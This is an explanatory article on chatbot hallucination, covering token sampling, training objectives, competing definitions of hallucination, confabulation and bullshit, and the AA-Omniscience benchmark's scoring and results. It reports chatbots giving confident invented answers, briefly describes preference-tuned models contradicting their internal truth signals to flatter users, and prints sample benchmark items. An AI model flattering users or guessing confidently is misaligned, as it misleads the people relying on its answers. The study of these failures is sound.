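# Hallucination, confabulation and obscurity in chatbots' answers to factual questions

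## How a chatbot answers a factual question from memory

A chatbot is a program that replies to typed messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each run on a large language model, a statistical model of text with billions of adjustable numbers that a developer has fitted to a very large body of writing. People ask chatbots for facts, such as the meaning of an abbreviation or a person's date of birth. The answers are fluent and often correct, but some are false or unsupported, yet worded just as confidently as the correct ones. Such an answer is usually called a hallucination. These errors seem to be most common with obscure facts, meaning those that few texts mention.

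Researchers disagree about whether chatbots' factual errors are inherent in the technology or result from how developers train and grade it. The dispute is hard to follow without a rough picture of how a chatbot gets from a question to an answer. The question "What does PGGB stand for?" can illustrate the steps. PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, which *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) describes as a software tool for representing the variation among many genomes in a single structure.

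### From question to answer, one token at a time

Before a language model processes a question, software splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a plain-language guide for researchers, gives the typical vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Frequency determines which strings are included, so a common word such as "stand" has its own token, while a rare string like "PGGB", the name of a genomics tool, is probably split into two or more fragments that have nothing to do with genomes.

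The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token number and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The calculations use the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. In Barolo's example, a model given the phrase "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

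The program then picks one token. Always taking the most probable token makes for dull, repetitive text, so most chatbots draw at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature (τ) controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If there were only two tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 would change these to about 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 2 would change them to about 55% and 45%. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

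The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write for a sequence of n words as

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one word (in practice, one token) given everything before it.

The PGGB question can illustrate this with invented figures. Suppose that after "PGGB stands for" a model gives 20% to the token that opens "PanGenome" and spreads the other 80% thinly over many wrong tokens. The right token is by far the most likely, but sampling at temperature 1 still picks a wrong one 80% of the time. Once the text reads "PGGB stands for Polynomial", the model conditions every later token on "Polynomial", so "Gaussian" becomes a plausible next word even though the answer is already wrong.

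Sampling is also why a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and getting three different titles, all wrong. The chatbot also gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, all wrong.

Many current models generate a stretch of working text, often called thinking, before the answer proper. That text comes out of the same loop.

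### What the training rewards

The weights get most of their content during pretraining. The model processes web pages, books, articles and computer code, and at each position it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens before it is given the actual one. The penalty, or loss, at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.01. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this process many times. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) lists about 15.6 trillion tokens of pretraining text for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and about 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B.

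This training, called next-token prediction, needs no human labels because the text itself supplies the correct next token at every position. As OpenAI points out, this also means that no statement in the text is labeled true or false. Expanding PGGB correctly lowers a model's loss because geneticists wrote those words. If many people had written a wrong expansion, predicting it would lower the loss just as well. Much of what people write is true, so a model that predicts their writing closely will reproduce many truths, even though the loss doesn't measure truth.

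Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet a chatbot. Barolo notes that a base model treats even an instruction as a passage to complete. Given the PGGB question, it might produce an answer, another quiz question, or the rest of a forum thread, since any of these could follow such a sentence on the web.

Post-training turns the base model into something that answers. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes three kinds, and each rewards something different:

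- Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on example dialogues, so the model gains by matching the demonstration. Barolo gives about 13,000 human-written demonstrations for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system; developers now often use millions of examples, many of them machine-made.
- Preference tuning starts from comparisons. People, or other models, rank several answers to the same prompt. In the classic version a separate network learns to predict the rankings and its score becomes the reward, so the model gains by producing what the judges tended to prefer.
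- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with a program, such as a software test or an exact-match check against a reference answer. If that check pays 1 for "PanGenome Graph Builder" and 0 for everything else, an invented expansion and "I don't know" earn the same.

All of these chatbots generate text one token at a time, both before and after post-training. Post-training changes the weights, so the probabilities no longer estimate what the next token would be in ordinary web text. The common remark that chatbots "just predict the next word" confuses this way of generating text with next-token prediction, which is strictly a training objective and only one of the objectives that shaped the weights.

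Outsiders can study how training changes some open models, because the developers released a copy after each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses several of these, including OLMo 2 7B, which is available as a base model and in versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. A researcher can ask all four the same question and see at which stage a habit appears. The companies behind the best-known chatbots disclose much less about how they made them.

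### Facts without records

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights, without looking anything up. Comparing it to a store of entries, as the word "knowledge" suggests, is useful mainly for showing how the two differ.

Training a language model on a sentence about the PanGenome Graph Builder (PGGB) changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the model also uses those weights for grammar, French and the rules of chess. The fact remains as a tendency for certain tokens to become more probable after certain stretches of text. A database of software names would return its row for PGGB, or an empty result if it had none, but a language model has no such rows.

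A model always produces some token, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one whatever the question. It can produce "I don't know", but only as another string of tokens, and every expansion that would fit the sentence takes probability away from it. Expansions are favored because the web is full of abbreviations followed by their meanings, so a model can learn that pattern thoroughly without having learned what this particular abbreviation stands for. OpenAI similarly contrasts spelling, which follows consistent patterns and which large models rarely get wrong, with rare, arbitrary facts, which can't be predicted from patterns.

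Whether a model answers correctly also depends on which part of the fact the question gives and which part it asks for. A model may correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk, an example from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026). A user can search a database by either column. Kalai and colleagues remark that a neural network is a less reliable source of publication titles than a database filled from the same training data.

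A chatbot that can search the web generates a search request. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the text from which the model generates its next tokens. The answer can then use information from a retrieved page as well as from the model's weights, although the model may still misread the page.

### Three answers to the PGGB question

On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, put the PGGB question to ChatGPT running GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek with its "DeepThink" mode on. Their note about web search is garbled, but it seems to mean that none of the chatbots used it.

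ChatGPT said the letters could stand for different things, then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, although no word in that name begins with B. DeepSeek opened with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots declined to answer or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

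Three replies to one question can't show how often this happens, but they are useful because an answer like these can result from more than one fault.

The simplest explanation is that the model never learned the fact. Garrison and colleagues posted their preprint in April 2023, and *A draft human pangenome reference*, which relied on PGGB, appeared the following month. Both predate the end of GPT-5's training data, which Barolo gives as 30 September 2024. But the papers may still be missing from that data, or the fact may have appeared there only once or twice, which can be too little to have a lasting effect on the model's answers. Nobody outside OpenAI can check which of these applies.

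A model may get a fact wrong because it never learned it, or because it learned it but failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues call these cases "empty shelves" and "lost keys", and they found a way to distinguish them using only the model's replies. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and either let it complete the sentence or asked for the missing item directly. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions without the passage, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. The model replied to each question eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable replies were correct. It counted as having stored the fact if it passed either storage test, and as knowing the fact if it passed all four recall questions.

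By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, and 11 or 12% with thinking. Some of the gap arises because the recall test is much stricter than the storage test. Wikipedia also favours prominent facts, so the models may have stored a smaller share of facts about specialist software. Still, a wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing from the weights.

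PGGB could be a lost key, but there is only weak evidence for this. The abstract by Garrison and colleagues gives the full name first and then the abbreviation in brackets, so a question that starts from the abbreviation reverses that order. In the Wikipedia test, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the original order and 74% when the question reversed it. However, other texts may give the abbreviation first, and Kalai and colleagues did not test whether any of the three models had stored the name. The completion test would also be hard to use here, because a passage about building pangenome graphs gives away most of the answer.

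Whichever of these explanations is right, each chatbot also erred by answering when it could have declined. Kalai and colleagues observe that a reliable human assistant would have admitted ignorance or asked for context, and the chatbots could have generated the text of either reply. The three replies are not enough to establish whether anything inside the models indicated that the answer was missing.

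Calderon and colleagues propose larger models or broader training data to help with facts that a model never stored, and changes in post-training to help with facts that it stored but cannot recall. Neither remedy trains a model to decline when it has no answer.

The causes are more contentious. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, call hallucination "an inherent consequence" of generating statistically plausible text. OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues identify two causes. Pretraining creates a statistical pressure towards false answers, and later grading models by the share of questions they get right encourages them to keep guessing. The pressure from pretraining may not be specific to next-word prediction. In the 2025 preprint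 of their paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, which shares its title with OpenAI's blog post, Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis does not rely on properties of next-word prediction.

Each of these failures could come from next-token prediction itself or from the way developers train and grade the model afterwards.

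## What hallucination, confabulation and bullshit mean

DeepSeek said PGGB stands for "Perfect Guard Group Buy". This is a hallucination under nearly any definition, because it is false and the chatbot presented it as fact. Many other bad answers are harder to classify. Researchers use the same words for different failures, and some include a suspected cause in their definitions, which assumes an answer to the dispute over whether next-token prediction or later training causes the failures.

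### Hallucination

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception without an external stimulus, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how reliable users find chatbots. Computer scientists first used the word in a favorable sense, which *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces to work on images, where it covered useful tricks such as adding detail to a low-resolution picture. Researchers in machine translation later used it for fluent translations unrelated to the original sentence. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of definitions across fields, found hardly any outside computer science before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and no consistent definition anywhere.

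Later work relies on distinctions from research on summarization. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as any part of a summary that the original document doesn't support, whether or not it is true. Trained annotators judged one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles, some written by computer systems and some by BBC journalists, and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries.

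Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it brings in material from elsewhere. One article in their study reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic error because Khan and the office both appear in the article, and another made an extrinsic error by writing "Nigel Goldsmith". A third system put the election in 2016, as did the BBC's journalist. The article doesn't give the year, so this is also an extrinsic hallucination, even though it is correct. Maynez and colleagues call such cases factual hallucinations and accept them when they improve a summary, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the study were wrong.

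Ji and colleagues defined hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", a definition many later papers repeat. They kept the words intrinsic and extrinsic but changed the test. An intrinsic hallucination now contradicts the source, as when an article gives 2019 as the year an Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. By this test, "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" probably becomes extrinsic, because the article doesn't confirm or contradict it. Two studies using the different definitions could therefore report different shares of intrinsic hallucinations in the same summaries, even if the researchers agree on how every sentence compares with its source.

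The computational linguist Kees van Deemter criticized such classifications in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), which deals mainly with systems that turn data into text. Van Deemter argued that researchers were still unclear about basic matters of evaluation, and proposed a synthesis based on logic. Under this approach, an output has added something if it doesn't follow from the input, and has left something out if the input doesn't follow from it. The Ebola summary does both, since it drops the true date and adds a false one, but the single label "intrinsic" doesn't record the omission. Van Deemter did not think logic settled the matter, and concluded that all current thinking about hallucination had limitations.

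When a chatbot answers from memory, the user has supplied no document for it to be faithful to. Ji and colleagues noted that hallucination in question answering had no standard definition yet, and that researchers tended to treat knowledge of the world as the source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) made a separate category for *factuality* hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or can't be verified against them. A *faithfulness* hallucination departs from the user's instructions, from a text in the conversation, or from something the model has already written. An answer can be faithful but false, as when a chatbot accurately summarizes a mistaken article.

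Huang and colleagues further divide factuality hallucinations into contradictions and fabrications. Saying that Thomas Edison invented the telephone is a contradiction, because reliable sources credit Alexander Graham Bell. Saying that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger" is a fabrication, because no source mentions such an animal. The distinction is not sharp, since a claim about a tiger that never existed is also false. But it matters for obscure facts, because a reader who checks an invented detail about a little-known person may find nothing that confirms or refutes it.

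Whether such unsupported claims are hallucinations at all depends on the definition. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, exclude them. They argue that every definition rests on three choices, which researchers often leave unstated:

- a reference world, which determines what is true (a document, a database, the real world);
- a view, meaning the part of that world the model can see when it answers;
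- a conflict policy, which ranks the sources when they disagree.

An answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false in the reference world. If the reference world doesn't determine whether a claim is true, the claim is labeled "unknown" and doesn't make the answer a hallucination.

This scheme is useful for comparing tests, but Liu and colleagues also describe hallucination more narrowly than their formula does. They reserve the word for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world, and exclude errors of incentive, in which a model may register uncertainty but training has led it to answer confidently anyway. The formula covers only whether a claim is false. GPT-5's "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" is therefore a hallucination under the formula but possibly not under their explanation, and nobody can tell from the answer alone which kind of error it is.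 One of the main theories of hallucination attributes it to those same incentives, so a definition that excludes the errors they cause would rule out that theory in advance.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as a *confident* incorrect response, where "confident" means only that the response expresses no uncertainty. If the year is wrong, "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987" is an error but not a hallucination, because it warns the reader to check. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four reported having done so. A falling hallucination rate could therefore mean that a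 model makes fewer errors or, on some definitions, that it hedges more of them.

A useful definition of a hallucination in a chatbot's answer to a factual question is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or has no support. The definition includes invented details that nobody can check, but not an honest "I'm not sure", and it doesn't specify what causes hallucinations.

### Confabulation

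Some researchers dislike the word "hallucination" because a language model perceives nothing. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) reports that Smith and colleagues made this objection in 2023 and preferred "confabulation". In medicine, confabulation is a disorder in which patients fill gaps in memory with false accounts, which they often believe with great confidence, without trying to deceive anyone. Clinicians associate it with brain damage.

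The comparison fits the PGGB replies fairly well, since each chatbot filled a gap with something fluent, but it is still a metaphor from human psychology. A confabulating patient misreports events they lived through and presumably believes the story, whereas it is unclear whether a language model believes anything. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred the term "fabrication", and *AI Hallucinations* favors "fact fabrication" because it lacks the negative associations of a psychiatric symptom. In ordinary English, though, fabricating evidence is deliberate.

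"Confabulation" also has a narrower technical sense. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) uses it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the random choice of tokens. Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70B gave four different functions for a protein called STARD10 in four attempts, from regulating cell division to regulating fat metabolism. The three dissertation titles that a chatbot attributed to Adam Kalai show the same pattern.

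Farquhar and colleagues deliberately exclude answers that are consistently wrong because the training data was wrong, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where a model "lies" to obtain a reward. These errors can look the same to a user, but Farquhar and colleagues think that they have different mechanisms and that a single label for all of them is unhelpful. The restriction also suits their method, which samples several answers and measures how much the meanings vary, so it can't detect an error that is the same in every answer.

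Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, keep this sense but add that the cause is the model answering without the necessary knowledge. Inconsistent answers alone can't show this. In Farquhar and colleagues' own example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The model had presumably learned something about the drug. Facts that a model has stored but often fails to recall, which Calderon and colleagues call "lost keys", could produce the same mixture.

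Kim and colleagues now use "confabulation" for something close to the reverse, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. Their test starts from a question that the model got wrong. The researchers ask it again in up to 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and sampling settings, and sort the result as follows:

1. If any version produces the right answer, the error is a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from a psychological finding: asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.
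2. If no version produces the right answer but at least one produces an expression of uncertainty, the case is not a hallucination.
3. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation.

A second attempt can get the sotorasib question right, so Farquhar and colleagues would call the error a confabulation, while Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion. If a model repeats a mistake under every wording, only Kim and colleagues would call it a confabulation. The error about the title of Kalai's dissertation would meet both definitions of confabulation if the title kept changing and no paraphrase of the question ever produced the true one.

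Kim and colleagues defend their use of "confabulation" by citing clinical usage, where the word refers to missing or inaccessible memories, regardless of how much the patient's story varies. They also have a practical reason, since they expect simple fixes such as rewording to help with semantic illusions, and confabulations to require new information or retraining. However, their label depends on how many paraphrases have been tried. Another paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but not the reverse, so the count of confabulations is only an upper limit on how many facts the model can't retrieve. In their tests, the labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases. Farquhar and colleagues' sense is the better default for chatbots' answers, because it describes the answers themselves and doesn't depend on whether the fact is stored in the model's weights.

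### Bullshit

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater rejected both words in a 2024 article called *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They take their term from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which separates bullshit from lying. A liar misrepresents the facts, or what the liar takes the facts to be. A bullshitter may do neither, and simply has no regard for whether the words are true. A student who hasn't done the reading and tries to sound knowledgeable in class is a typical case. The argument about chatbots runs roughly as follows:

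1. Speech is bullshit if whoever produces it is indifferent to its truth.
2. Developers build language models to produce plausible, human-sounding text, and the models have no concern for truth.
3. So a language model's output is bullshit, even when it is true.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater defend the second premise with a dilemma. If ChatGPT has no intentions, then it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, which aims at producing convincing text. Either way, they argue, it is indifferent to the truth. They call text produced with this indifference *soft* bullshit, which doesn't require an intent to mislead. *Hard* bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They suggest, more tentatively, that ChatGPT produces this too, because its function is to pass for an ordinary conversation partner.

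Frankfurt's own text is a problem for the first premise. In a passage quoted in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Frankfurt adds a positive condition on the bullshitter: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." If that condition is necessary, soft bullshit isn't bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater answer that some of Frankfurt's own examples don't meet it. In one of them, Fania Pascal, who was unwell, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog, and she was hardly trying to deceive anyone about her purposes. Hicks and his colleagues conclude that there are several related kinds of bullshit.

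A looser definition that requires only indifference to truth would also cover a rock. The paper replies that a rock produces no text, while ChatGPT produces sentences that look like assertions, and its design makes them convincing. This is reasonable, but the argument then also depends on what the developers designed the model to do, which is the subject of the second premise. The paper adds that if ChatGPT is not an agent, it is a "bullshit machine", and the bullshitter is the person who uses it without caring whether the result is true. That describes a student who hands in a generated essay, but not someone who asks what PGGB stands for and wants to know.

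One objection to the second premise is that true sentences are often the most likely continuation of a text. The authors accept that they often are, and that a model may well be right more often than chance. They reply that good human bullshit usually contains some truth too, which helps make it persuasive.

Post-training is harder to reconcile with Hicks, Humphries and Slater's view. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reinforces correct answers but not plausible wrong ones. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) went further in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, training an Alibaba model on factual questions with a reward for correct answers, a penalty for errors and zero for abstaining. Part of Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument for hard bullshit is that a selection process can give a system goals in much the way that intentions do. By that reasoning, if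 selecting for human-like text gives a model the goal of seeming human, selecting for correct answers should give it, to some degree, the goal of being correct.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024) discussed OpenAI's plans to train models in step-by-step reasoning. It doubted that this would eliminate factual errors, and questioned whether the result would still be a language model or some broader form of AI. The first doubt has held up, since reasoning models still make such errors. The second in effect concedes that the paper's argument may not apply to these models, which are now common.

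The argument's claim that developers aim only at plausible text describes a base model much better than a chatbot after extensive post-training. A defender of the argument could reply that no training reward measures truth itself. Rewards measure agreement with a reference answer or the approval of a judge, and only on questions that somebody can grade. An exam candidate who guesses also gets more marks by being right, without caring about the subject. A reward for truth may also have little effect, since Terven and colleagues found no consistent gains from the changes to reinforcement learning that they tested. These are fair points about how well the training works, but they don't show that developers aim only at plausible text.

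If even true answers are bullshit, the word can't be used to count errors. Proponents of the term would accept that, because they use it to describe how the model produces answers. They object that "hallucination" and "confabulation" both imply that something unusual happens when an answer is false, although the model generates true answers in the same way. They also worry that "hallucination" leads engineers to the wrong repair by implying that the model misperceives and only needs better inputs. They are right that the same token-by-token procedure produces both true and false answers. But what happens inside the model may still differ between recalling a fact and inventing one, and researchers can test whether it does.

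### Lying

On the traditional philosophical account, a liar tells another person something the liar believes to be false, and intends that person to believe it. The statement can still turn out to be true if the liar is mistaken. Researchers apply the word "hallucination" to a chatbot's statement without requiring that the chatbot believe or intend anything. A confabulating patient doesn't intend to deceive, and a bullshitter may have no view on the facts.

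To show that GPT-5 lied about PGGB, one would need evidence that it internally represented its expansion of the abbreviation as false and gave it in order to mislead. The three replies reported by Kalai and colleagues contain no such evidence. The cases closest to lying involve flattery. Huang and colleagues describe research suggesting that a model's internal activity carries information about whether a statement is true, and that models trained on human preferences sometimes contradict that information to agree with the user. It remains open whether such information amounts to a belief.

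### Five hard cases

The definitions agree on simple inventions but differ on less obvious cases. In every row of the table except the first, the chatbot is answering from memory. In the first row, the user has supplied a document that doesn't mention the point.

| Definition | Correct date, by luck | Copied misconception | True last year | Real paper, invented page number | Requested story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
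| Hallucination: unsupported by the document (Maynez and colleagues) | Yes, a factual one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the task calls for it |
| Hallucination: conflicts with facts or can't be verified (Huang and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if it follows the request |
| Hallucination: false in the reference world (Liu and colleagues) | No | Depends on the reference | Depends on its date | Yes | No, if the story is the reference |
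| Hallucination: confident and incorrect (Kim and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No correct answer to compare |
| Confabulation: wrong and arbitrary (Farquhar and colleagues) | No, though other attempts may be | No | No, if the answer is stable | Yes, if the number keeps changing | No |
| Confabulation: wrong under every rewording (Kim and colleagues) | No | If no rewording corrects it | If no rewording corrects it | If no rewording corrects it | No correct answer to compare |
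| Bullshit (Hicks, Humphries and Slater) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**A correct date reached by luck.** A model that has never learned a person's birthday and picks a day at random will be right about once in 365 attempts. A grader using a reference answer will mark that lucky guess correct, so measured accuracy always includes some luck. Under the serviceable definition above, the date is still a hallucination if "support" means a basis that the model had, but not if it means evidence somewhere in the world. Graders can check only for evidence in the world. Farquhar and colleagues' definition of confabulation requires a wrong answer, yet they describe the model as confabulating about sotorasib when its answers alternate between right and wrong. It seems best to apply "confabulation" to the pattern of answers rather than to the single lucky one.

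A chatbot can repeat a misconception from its training text. For example, many texts credit Edison alone with inventing the light bulb, although he improved on earlier designs. Huang and colleagues call a model's repetition of such a claim an imitative falsehood and count it as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues describe a benchmark, HalluLens, that judges some hallucinations against the model's pretraining data, and by that standard the Edison answer might not count as one. Next-token prediction has worked as intended here, and the error comes from the training text. Making a model abstain when its answers vary would not prevent this error, because the model gives the same answer each time.

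**An answer that was true last year.** Suppose a chatbot names a minister who has since left office. Liu and colleagues recommend checking answers against a dated reference, such as a particular snapshot of Wikipedia. This answer would be true by the old snapshot and false by a new one. Huang and colleagues list outdated knowledge among the sources of hallucination, but their example, a claim that Michelle Obama had announced her candidacy for president in 2024, was never true, so it illustrates invention. Kim and colleagues treat missing recent information as a typical cause of confabulation, but Farquhar and colleagues would not call the outdated answer a confabulation, because the chatbot gives it too consistently. The answer would be true if the chatbot added "as of last year", so whether it is false depends on exactly what the chatbot asserts.

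Liu and colleagues divide an answer into separate claims and count the answer as a hallucination if any claim is false, so an answer that cites a real paper with the right author, title and year but an invented page number still counts. The reported rate depends heavily on whether answers or claims are counted. If every answer in a test contained twenty claims and one of them was false, 100% of the answers but only 5% of the claims would be hallucinations. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to yes-or-no labels because errors differ in severity. In a summary of a medical consultation, wrongly recording that the patient vomited could affect treatment, but the same mistake about the patient's wife probably wouldn't. Similarly, a wrong page number is a nuisance to someone who has the paper but more serious in a court filing.

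A fictional story that the user asked for is a hallucination in the old, neutral sense of the word. Maynez and colleagues remark that open-ended writing *requires* a model to hallucinate in this sense. To exclude such stories, definitions meant for factual answers must require that the chatbot present the statement as fact. Even then, it can be unclear what the statement should be checked against. Liu and colleagues imagine a user who supplies a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The chatbot replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on question answering might call it correct. A definition of bullshit that requires only indifference to truth covers the requested story, and it covers human novelists as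 well. Frankfurt also requires that speakers deceive others about what they are doing, which would exclude novelists.

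## How often chatbots answer factual questions wrongly

Suppose a chatbot gets 100 factual questions. It answers 40 correctly and 30 wrongly, and says "I don't know" to the other 30. It is wrong on 30% of all the questions, but 43% of the 70 answers it gives are wrong. It also gives a wrong answer to 50% of the 60 questions that it fails to answer correctly. A headline could use any of these figures accurately if the writer explained what it was a share of.

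The figures differ because they measure different parts of reliability. Accuracy depends mostly on how much a model knows. Its rate of wrong answers also depends on how readily it abstains when it doesn't know. None of these percentages shows whether users can tell wrong answers from right ones, which matters because an error a user spots does little harm.

### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It scores knowledge and willingness to abstain separately. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). One question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme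 Court case. The answer is Faulkner County.

An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed the bad ones. For example, it dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a particular web page rather than of the subject. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they tried each one on models from several companies to make sure that the final set was hard. The error rates therefore describe difficult specialist questions, and a chatbot would presumably do much better on everyday ones.

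The models answer without web search, other tools or supporting documents. They are instructed to give only the answer, or to say if they don't know or need more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". People rarely add such a warning to their own questions, so a model may abstain less in ordinary use than in the test.

Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each reply with a reference answer and gives it one of four grades. Jackson and colleagues illustrate them with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, for which the reference answer is 24.8:

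- "24.8" is correct.
- "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but lacks the detail that the question asked for.
- "28.0" is incorrect.
- A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as not attempted.

These grades fit the idea of hallucination as a confident error fairly well. One example in the grader's instructions is a question about who originally proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The correct answer is Carl Ginet. A model that says it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, gets "not attempted" rather than "incorrect". But if a question asks for a version number and the reference answer is "1.5.0", the grader marks "1.5" as incorrect, and few people would call that a hallucination.

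Jackson and colleagues calculate three scores from the grades. If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *a* the number of abstentions, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The net score, which the paper calls the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. It adapts a scoring idea from the research behind SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of short factual questions. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention or a partial answer scores zero.

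The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model missed, meaning those it didn't get right. It is the share of these on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. Readers can easily mistake it for the error rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions. Artificial Analysis doesn't report the error rate as one of its main scores, but readers can calculate it by subtracting the net score from the accuracy, with both as percentages, or by multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions that the model missed.

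### The first results

Most models did badly on the test when it came out in November 2025. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its "high" reasoning setting, were the most accurate, each answering 39% of the questions correctly. But GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the 61% of questions it didn't get right. It was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions, more than it got right.

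Claude 4.1 Opus, from Anthropic, had slightly lower accuracy, at 36%, but abstained more often. It was wrong on about 31% of the questions and had the best net score, 4.8. According to the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), only three models (Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4) gave more right answers than wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues admit that a model that abstained from every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36.

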